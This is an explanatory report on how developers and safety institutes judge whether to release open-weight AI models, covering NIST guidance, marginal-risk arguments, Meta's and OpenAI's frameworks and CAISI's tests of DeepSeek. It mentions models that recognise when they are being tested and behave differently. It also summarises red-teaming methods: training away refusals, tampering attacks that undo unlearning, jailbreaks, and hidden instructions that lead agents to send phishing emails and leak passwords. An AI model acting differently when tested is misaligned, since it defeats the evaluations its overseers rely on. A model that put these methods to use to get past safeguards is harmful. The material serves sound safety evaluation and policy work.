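NIST AI 800-1 is the most detailed guidance for developers on managing misuse from any safety institute's parent body. The American institute wrote it, and following it was always voluntary. The two drafts differ in how firmly they recommend that developers set a limit.

The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024) asks developers to imagine how particular kinds of attacker might misuse a planned model, and to define a risk threshold for each case. It says developers should weigh the model's benefits when setting these thresholds and may revise them later, for example if they come to expect larger benefits. They should publish the weights, or offer the model through an API, only when the risk is within their own tolerance. Otherwise they should decide whether to modify, delay or cancel the release.

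NIST suggests that a developer that learns of misuse after releasing a model's weights can at least apply the lesson to its next release decision. Before release, testers should assess what an attacker could do with the weights and other tools, and allow for any additional effort an attacker could put in beyond their own.

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the draft. The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI, sent a detailed response and later claimed that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

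The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025. NIST's summary of the changes, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), explains that the agency gave more weight to marginal risk and made the guidance more useful to developers of open models. In the new draft, NIST no longer asks developers to define a threshold for each kind of attack. It asks them to consider risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances" and to decide whether to modify or delay the release if they cannot manage the risk. NIST removed the word "canceled" from that recommendation.

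The practical difference may be small, since both drafts let developers choose their own limits and the second still calls for them to record why a release was within their tolerance. But outsiders can check a release against an explicit threshold. If Heron's developer had written down "no more than five networks better than existing models", anyone who saw the test results could tell that Heron had exceeded the limit. A general statement about the company's risk tolerance would be much easier to interpret loosely.

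The second draft is more concrete on open weights. NIST suggests that developers consider offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before releasing the weights. This staged release would catch some problems that laboratory tests miss, but not all, because API users cannot change the model as freely as people who have the weights. If few problems appear in the first months, that might only mean the API's filters were working.

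President Trump revoked the executive order behind NIST's guidance five days after the second draft came out. NIST took comments on the draft until 15 March 2025 but appears not to have published a final version.

### Safety cases, joint tests and ISO standards

UK AISI worked on a different way to justify a release, called a safety case. It starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not cause an unacceptable increase in cyberattacks", and breaks it down into smaller claims that tests or other evidence can support. Engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. In November 2024, researchers from UK AISI and GovAI published a template for the simplest kind of AI safety case, which argues that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm.

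To use the template, a developer first describes the attacks it is worried about. It then chooses test tasks that should be easier than those attacks and shows that the model fails them even when skilled testers try to get its best performance. Readers can follow the argument from the test results to the conclusion and look for the weakest step. A critic might say, for instance, that the tasks were harder than a real attack or that the testers gave up too soon.

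Heron's developer could not make this kind of case, since the model breaks into 20 practice networks. If Heron were closed, the developer could instead argue from evidence that its filters and monitoring work. That argument is mostly unavailable for an open release. The developer would have to argue that Heron adds little to existing dangers, or that society can defend itself against the additional attacks. Those claims are harder to test than a filter. Safety cases also don't settle how much harm is acceptable, so someone has to define "unacceptable" before a developer can show that its model meets the standard.

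In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. Its members agreed on a common outline for assessing the risks of advanced AI and compared their test methods in a joint exercise. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights had been public for four months, for general knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to make things up. The exercise could improve the institutes' methods, but it came too late to affect the release and did not cover weapons or hacking. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

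ISO's published AI standards deal with how a company manages risk. ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and an outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks. Neither sets a level of capability or risk above which a developer must keep a model's weights private, so a company could follow both and still choose a very permissive limit. European and Chinese standards bodies have since worked on parts of this question within their own legal systems.

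No safety institute has published a binding limit for open release. The British and American institutes would need new powers to do so. Officials in both countries have recognised that withholding weights is one of the strongest safeguards. But as Zhang points out, governments have no clear procedure for deciding to withhold them after a worrying test result.

### Marginal risk

Without an official limit, much of the argument over particular releases is about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave the best-known account of the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They objected that many people warning about open models showed only that a model could help with something harmful, without considering whether a search engine or an older tool could help just as much.

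One proposed method for assessing a danger has six steps. The assessor identifies the threat, estimates how large it already is without open models, and examines the existing defences against it. The assessor then reviews the evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the assessment.

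Phishing emails show why the steps matter. An open model can write a convincing email, but so can a competent criminal, and email providers already filter suspicious messages while browsers block many malicious links. If those defences work as well on AI-written text, the additional risk may be small even though the model is very good at the task. If cheap, personalised emails get past them more often, the risk is larger. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. They concluded that, for many kinds of misuse, the research of the time was insufficient to determine how much risk open models added.

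Comparing a model with those already available is a better way to judge a single release than asking whether the model is dangerous in the abstract. If an equally capable open model is already available, keeping Heron private would deprive honest users of its benefits and do little to stop criminals. The method is harder to apply to a series of releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable at the time.

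Suppose the risk from open models starts at 100 on some scale, and five successive releases each raise it by 10% from its level at the time. The risk rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and then 161. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added only 10%, but together the five releases have raised the risk by 61%.

Heron's rule has the same weakness. When the best open model can break into 14 practice networks, the rule allows the release of one that breaks into 19. That model becomes the new baseline, so the limit rises to 24 for the next model and to 39 by the fifth in the series. Heron failed with 20, but it would pass easily if its developer waited for someone else to publish the model that scores 19. OpenAI's last step with GPT-2 had this problem on a smaller scale.

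One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If the limit were 10% above the original level of 100, the first release would pass and the second would fail. But a fixed baseline soon becomes unrealistic. Once several developers have published stronger models, keeping another one private does little good, and a developer with a new but unremarkable model would be penalised for others' releases. Defences also improve, so an ability that was alarming in 2024 may be less dangerous later.

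It makes more sense to use each comparison for a different decision. A developer deciding whether to publish one model should compare it with what people can already download. Somebody also has to track the total risk and decide when it is too high, which no single developer is well placed to do. A government could do it, perhaps by setting an overall limit and reviewing it every year, but none of the institutes has been given that job.

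The baseline is also open to dispute. A developer might compare its model with the best open model, with closed models that a determined person can trick, or with a library and a search engine. Each comparison gives a different answer, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose the most flattering one. Bengio and colleagues add that the effects of a release depend heavily on circumstances and are hard to estimate even in principle.

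### Which attacker a test assumes

The estimate of harm also depends on who is trying to misuse the model. Heron might be almost useless to a teenager with a laptop but valuable to a criminal group that can spend six months adapting it. A test result that doesn't specify the attacker is hard to compare with a threshold, or with another company's result.

Zhang submitted his paper as a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing in June 2026. He proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run a test, using six attributes:

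- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the relevant field, such as virology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- the time available

Each attribute has several levels, which he bases on research into terrorism, biological weapons and cybersecurity. He compares the method to the plans that medical researchers publish before a clinical trial, which make it harder to change the question after seeing the results. A company that tested Heron against an amateur with one week could not later present the result as evidence about organised crime.

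NIST's second draft already included some of this. An appendix on chemical and biological weapons distinguishes organised groups, individual scientists and lone actors with little expertise. NIST recommends assessing their knowledge, time, materials and ability to use AI models, including whether they can fine-tune a model or get around its safeguards. Zhang adds a common scale that different developers could use for different kinds of attack.

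The method is especially useful for open models. The developer of a closed model can watch who misuses it and adjust its assumptions, but a developer that publishes weights has to consider in advance everyone who might download them, including people who will have better tools in two years. This is a reason to test against a stronger attacker than those active today.

A common scale would still leave two problems. First, tests can reveal a danger but cannot prove that there is none, as the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic reported that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes build weapons of mass destruction. Second, Zhang does not address how much risk is acceptable. Two developers using his taxonomy might agree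 that Heron would help a skilled group of five people within a month, but still disagree about whether to publish it.

### A cost-benefit argument about biological weapons

Most thresholds are based on the assumption that a developer should withhold a model once it becomes dangerous enough. Greenblatt questioned this in June 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. He expected that if developers openly released models that really could help amateurs make biological weapons, a great many people would die, but he thought the releases might still be worth it.

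Greenblatt estimates that open release would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average. There would be none in most years, but a small chance of a pandemic would raise the average. He puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks the models would increase the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. These figures don't quite match, because an increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and it would take about 0.3% to reach 100,000. Worse pandemics than COVID-19 could make up some of the difference, and Greenblatt stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. He compares open release with a world where only closed models have this ability and their safeguards work well, so if those safeguards were weaker, open release would add fewer deaths.

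He then values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset it, open weights would have to increase world output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models as closed services. He doubts they would, so on ordinary economic grounds he thinks the models should stay closed.

A larger danger changes his conclusion. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes linked to AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights could reduce that danger by helping safety researchers outside the big companies. They could fine-tune a model however they liked, study versions that do not refuse requests, and examine the model's internal workings. Releasing weights would also let the public see what AI can do, which might lead governments to take the risks more seriously.

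Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open releases would need to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths. Nobody can measure an effect so small. The releases could just as easily increase the toll, since Greenblatt concedes that open weights might also help outside researchers make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably harmful. His argument therefore depends on his judgement that the help to safety research is larger, which he acknowledges he has not fully justified. Anyone who thinks a takeover is much less likely would also need a larger proportional reduction to offset the deaths.

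The benefit to research may be smaller than it looks. One reader of the post found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, R1 and V3. They mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep their most capable models closed and preserve most of the benefit by publishing small ones. Another commenter replied that researchers do use Llama models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to larger ones. Greenblatt says the benefits of publishing weights would be much lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Giving them that access would be a safer way to support their research than publishing a model that could help start a pandemic.

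Other readers challenged the estimated harm. One pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk, but thought a few slightly competent attempts were enough to justify his low probabilities. Publicity about one attack could also inspire more.

His practical advice is more cautious than the calculation suggests. He would not campaign for such releases, and he advises people who worry mainly about a takeover not to campaign against them. He still thinks companies should keep their safety promises and that publishing a model without seriously testing for the danger would be unacceptable. He also thinks a company that releases a model likely to exceed the threshold should at least remove virology from its training data and call for better screening of synthetic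 DNA orders.

Greenblatt also thinks open release would probably do more harm than good once models reach certain capabilities. One is significantly speeding up AI research, perhaps by making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast. Another is being able to copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help. He expects the danger from biological weapons to rise sharply once models can speed up the development of new biological weapons. These are also capability thresholds, but they are higher than Anthropic's threshold for helping amateurs.

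Even if Greenblatt's estimates were right, a company would have no obvious authority to act on them. The people who might die in a pandemic would not have agreed to that risk in return for better safety research. Greenblatt accepts this, and calls releasing such a model "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision. He gives the example of a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly.

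## 2025: developers test open models for the worst case before release

### Meta's three risk levels and Llama 4

Meta was openly releasing the weights of its best models when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so its risk thresholds had to cover releases it could not take back. Meta (2025) published the thresholds in its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit.

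The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each danger, Meta wrote "threat scenarios" that describe an essential part of an attack. In one, an AI system breaks into a fully patched company network from start to finish, for much less than criminals charge for this. In another, a small group without much skill carries out complex laboratory procedures. Meta sorts each new model into one of three levels according to how much it would help an attacker.

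| Level | What the model would do | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Uniquely enable" a threat scenario, with no way to reduce the risk | Stop development |
| High | Help significantly with a scenario, without making it possible | Keep the model private and try to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | Give no significant help | Release the model |

Meta built marginal risk into the definition of its highest risk level, which requires that a model "uniquely enables" a scenario. This means the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, the definition would clear a very dangerous model if a competitor's model could do the same damage. Below the highest level, Meta also weighs a model's benefits.

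Meta gave no figure for "significant" help because it thought the science of testing was not yet good enough to set one. Under Meta's rules, Heron's lead of six practice networks could make it a high-risk model, which must stay private, or a moderate-risk one, which Meta may publish. A leadership team at Meta would decide, and could ask for more tests or safeguards. Outside experts might advise the team but could not veto its decision.

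Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. In the model card, the technical summary that accompanies a release, Meta described tests of whether Llama 4 would help people plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons. Meta also tested whether the models could automate cyberattacks or exploit security flaws. It concluded that they did not plausibly enable a cyber catastrophe.

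Meta published no scores for these tests. The release implied that Meta had rated Llama 4 as moderate, but outsiders could not tell how close the models had come to the next level, or how hard the testers had tried to get around the models' refusals. Some people distrusted even the ordinary benchmark scores that Meta published. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta AI executive had to deny claims that the company had trained its models on test questions.

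### Why ordinary tests understate the risk of an open model

Developers usually test a model in the form they plan to release. They send it dangerous requests and record how often it refuses and how useful its answers are when it doesn't. For an open model, these tests give only a lower bound on the help an attacker could get, because anyone with the weights can alter the model and try again.

One of OpenAI's tests for its open model gpt-oss asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. As released, the model scored zero because it refused to answer, which a tester might have mistaken for a lack of useful knowledge. After OpenAI's researchers trained away the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

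In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge in models that had gone through "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove it. They used five attacks that changed only the model's input and six that changed its weights or its internal calculations while it ran.

The best unlearning methods failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning. A step is one small update to the weights, and training a model from scratch takes many thousands of them. The knowledge had evidently remained in the models, even though ordinary questions did not bring it out. Che and colleagues also found that attacks on the model itself helped predict how well new attacks through its inputs would work, and that these predictions tended to overestimate the attacks' success. Developers of closed models therefore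 have a reason to run such tests too.

Even these tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could make a model do, since an attacker may find a method the testers did not try. The tests are also expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the computing cost of fine-tuning as a particular obstacle to checking the thousands of models on sites such as Hugging Face. That cost is less of an excuse for a large developer testing one model it has just trained before release.

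### OpenAI delays gpt-oss

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of a large language model for the first time since GPT-2. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay to the release, which had been planned for the following week. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August.

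*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main worst-case test. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, tested what a capable attacker could do with the larger version. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build an equally good model from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods, which were probably better than those most real attackers would have.

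OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on them fell to nearly zero, and its general ability hardly suffered. OpenAI then tried to make the model as good as possible at biology and, in a separate effort, at hacking.

They compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. This showed how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. They also compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, in a version that did not refuse biology questions.

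The comparison with o3 connected the scores to OpenAI's risk threshold. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so if gpt-oss was still weaker than o3 after the extra training, it was probably below it too.

### What the tests found

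For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it to answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory instructions. They then gave it four tests.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Result for gpt-oss after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts and roughly level with the Chinese models |
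| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point above o3 and about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out what went wrong in unpublished experiments | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below o3 and clearly above the Chinese models |

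OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for the study. Biologists wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory but that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone made a particular mistake. The test is closer to practical work than a quiz on published facts, though the model does no hands-on laboratory work.

Extra training made gpt-oss much better at several biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it learned more. It was usually the strongest of the open models, by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not substantially advance what was possible.

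A small difference between models does not mean either is harmless. Zhang notes that the best open and closed models were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on one test of practical biological knowledge. The models were also close to OpenAI's own threshold for High capability in biology. In July 2025 the company had started treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that area.

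The hacking results were less worrying. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The training raised the score slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On five simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints.

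Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably be noticed.

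The researchers did not retrain the Chinese models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But their training data for gpt-oss was limited and included no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and they gave the model only simple tools. A real attacker might therefore get more out of gpt-oss than they did. This makes the study better evidence that gpt-oss resembled existing models than that the researchers had found the most it could do.

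### Who could have overruled OpenAI

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio finished too early to include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, also commented on OpenAI's method. OpenAI acted on some of the recommendations but not all.

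Only people at OpenAI could have stopped the release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model was below the High capability threshold in biology and hacking. The company's leadership made the decision, and its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch. SecureBio and METR could only advise, CAISI had no veto, and the European Commission's AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until August 2026.

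On the evidence it published, OpenAI's decision was reasonable. It had delayed a product, simulated a strong attacker and described its methods in enough detail for critics to find weaknesses. Meta had done much less of this in public for Llama 4. But OpenAI had also written the definition of High, chosen the reviewers and judged the results. If the tests had gone badly, the public would have depended on it to cancel a release it had already announced.

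Wallace and colleagues accepted that minor increases in risk could add up over successive releases, and thought that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. Developers would then need safeguards that still work after the weights are released.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Several research groups had tried to train finished models so that later fine-tuning could not easily bring back harmful behaviour. In December 2024, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which repeated earlier tests of some of these methods with small changes, such as different random starting conditions or fine-tuning settings. Safeguards that had looked durable often failed. The original tests had shown that the safeguards resisted particular attacks, but an attacker whose first attempt fails can change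 the settings and try again.

A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. To find that text, they searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then used a small AI model to select which of those to remove.

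The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models still resisted substantially after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Safeguards that developers add after training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models also did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks, so filtering did not seem to make them worse for ordinary users.

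But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for instance through a search tool, so an attacker who has the right documents may not need to retrain it. The models in the experiment were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing material from general scientific knowledge.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. It had trained gpt-oss on about half as much biological material as it used for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant text, while half of a large collection may still be plenty for a model to learn from.

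Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Much of biology depends on experimental results that a model has to read somewhere, but a model that is good at ordinary programming already has many of the skills needed to attack software.

### UK AISI ranks the available measures

In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compared the measures available to developers of open models. It identified two as especially important. Curating the training data can make a model less dangerous, and full-access audits show how dangerous it is. In a full-access audit, auditors can examine and alter the model itself, so they can fine-tune it as an attacker would, which they could not do by only sending it questions.

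The researchers were less hopeful about fine-tuning a model to resist tampering. People could undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Users can remove the filters released with an open model, but the filters still help honest companies build safer products and may stop unsophisticated misusers. Hidden marks in a model's weights can help investigators trace copies, though a determined person can get around them.

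The institute also listed steps that do not require changing the model. A developer can release it in stages, check who its users are, or withhold the weights. If a released model proves harmful, the developer can slow its spread by stopping downloads and publishing a safer replacement.

The institute described its ratings as its technical staff's best guesses. It had also helped to produce *Deep Ignorance*, so it was not a neutral judge of data filtering, though Anthropic had reported similar results. The case for audits does not depend on filtering. If anything, a developer that relies on filtering needs an audit more, because someone has to check whether the model learned the dangerous knowledge anyway.

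OpenAI's own researchers did the fine-tuning for gpt-oss. Under the institute's approach, outside auditors could have tried their own methods and perhaps drawn out stronger capabilities, if OpenAI had agreed to give them access.

### Meta rewrites its rules

Meta moved away from open models after spending $14.3 billion in 2025 on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer. On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 rules with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

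The new rules make it easier for a model to count as high-risk. Previously it had to provide "significant uplift", but now it qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being a material factor in it. Meta also added scenarios in which people lose the ability to test or monitor an AI system.

The prescribed responses, however, are worded more permissively. "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models, and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk ones. The actual change is smaller, because under the 2025 rules staff already had to try to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, and under the new rules Meta may deploy such a model only after showing that its safeguards have done so.

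Those safeguards protect an open release only if they survive publication. Meta now says it will assume that attackers can retrain an open model. If it is considering releasing a model's weights, it will train the model in the dangerous subjects itself to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. In 2025 it had promised only in general terms to consider how someone might enhance a model. The new commitment is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

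Meta also requires harder hacking tests for any model that, given ten tries at each challenge, solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category. Until the model has completed the harder tests, Meta treats it as high-risk and does not deploy it. Allowing ten tries makes the threshold cautious, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try would have about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. To confirm the high-risk rating, Meta might require the model to complete a realistic attack on a company network without setting off any alarms.

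Meta's example for biological weapons is much less useful for open models. Meta suggests that a high-risk model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a standard set of questions, and at least 40% of the time when attackers use common tricks, though it may raise these figures where the risk is greater. But a model that refuses all dangerous requests at release can refuse almost none after someone retrains it, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. A high-risk open model would need another kind of evidence, such as proof that it lacks the dangerous knowledge, and Meta gives no comparable figure for that.

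Outsiders should learn more about future models than they did about Llama 4, because Meta promises a "preparedness report" with each major release, covering the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision. It also promises to update the report if it later publishes the weights of a closed model. Meta now says who is in charge, which it had not done in 2025. A Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments, under a Chief AI Officer who approves deployments. The Chief AI Officer also leads the division that builds the models, which is a weakness. The board oversees compliance, but nobody outside Meta has to agree to a release.

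These rules soon mattered for open models again. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported in August that Meta had released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

### How many developers run such tests

By 2026 OpenAI had shown that a developer could test an open model for the worst case before release, and Meta had promised to do the same. Most developers had not followed. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

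The review argues for "proportional evaluation" because developers designed most existing tests for closed models, which do not carry the same risks as open ones. Reusing those tests on an open model leaves out what people can do once they have the weights. The review does not show that all the other model families were dangerous, since some may have been too weak to do much harm. But if nobody has tested a retrained version of a model, neither the developer nor the public has good evidence of whether it is dangerous.

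Testing every small model as intensively as gpt-oss was tested would be wasteful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests basing the level of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that only equals them would go through standard tests, and developers would share safety guidance.

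This is a sensible way to divide a limited testing budget, but the comparison can mislead. If only filters stop the best closed models from helping a novice make a weapon, an open model with the same ability would get the lighter treatment, even though publishing it would make that help available without any filters. Developers should therefore also consider how dangerous the abilities are in themselves. The framework also notes that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use, which is a problem for any kind of testing.

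### Thinking Machines Lab's path to open weights

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, ran worst-case tests. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reported the launch of its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026. The company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI laboratories.

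Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gave a fuller account. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the model to help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found that Inkling would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models, or that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards.

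Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than open models already available for download. The test was less demanding than OpenAI's, because the company describes removing the refusals, whereas OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to become better at the dangerous tasks. The post includes no scores, so readers cannot judge how close the results were.

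For future models, the company proposes to widen access in stages. Selected users would first get access through an API. The model could then be opened to the public, with monitoring, and eventually its weights could be released. In 2019 OpenAI released larger and larger versions of GPT-2, whereas this proposal would give users increasingly powerful access to the same model.

One of the stages is a fine-tuning service, through which customers train the model on their own data while its weights stay on the company's computers. Ordinary API trials don't let users change the model. With this service, the company could see what people try to turn the model into and cut off anyone who misused it. The stage also suits Thinking Machines commercially, since it already sells such a service, called Tinker.

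Early access to a model could help defenders find and repair flaws in their software before others have similar tools. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to its closed model Mythos for this purpose. Thinking Machines would give vetted defenders early access to models that it might later publish, and safety researchers could study the models' internal workings during the same period.

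The company therefore asks both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. If hospitals and banks fix their software quickly, a model that was too dangerous to publish in January might be acceptable in June. This approach is more realistic than a permanent limit on what open models may do, but it is hard to apply. There is no agreed measure of readiness, and each stage of wider access also gives attackers more opportunities.

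Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should make the company pause. It plans to publish more detailed rules, including conditions for stopping.

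## September 2025 to July 2026: safety institutes measure models already released

In September 2025, the American and British safety institutes began doing part of the worst-case testing that some developers skip before publishing weights. They tested leading Chinese open-weight models, usually after release, and estimated how far each trailed the best closed models.

### CAISI's mission and legal standing

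On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to investigate foreign influence through rival countries' AI (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). CIO Dive reported his complaint that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

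In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) asked CAISI to study leading Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish how much they censor their answers or follow Chinese Communist Party talking points. The law firm Steptoe lists other subjects CAISI might examine with national security agencies, including biosecurity and weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) pointed out that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and what agencies did.

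The new name and tasks came without new legal powers, so the centre still could not demand a model or forbid a release. NIST (2025) explained that it would stay inside the agency and act as industry's main contact in government for testing. CAISI made further agreements in 2026 to test some models before release, but it needs no agreement to test a model whose weights are public, because it can download the files. Open models are therefore the easiest for the institute to examine, though they are also the hardest for anyone to withdraw if the results are bad.

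UK AISI had no statutory power to stop a release either. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but Parliament had passed no such law by autumn 2026.

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese open-weight models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks.

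The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every test of ability. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In one test, CAISI ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated office, they sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

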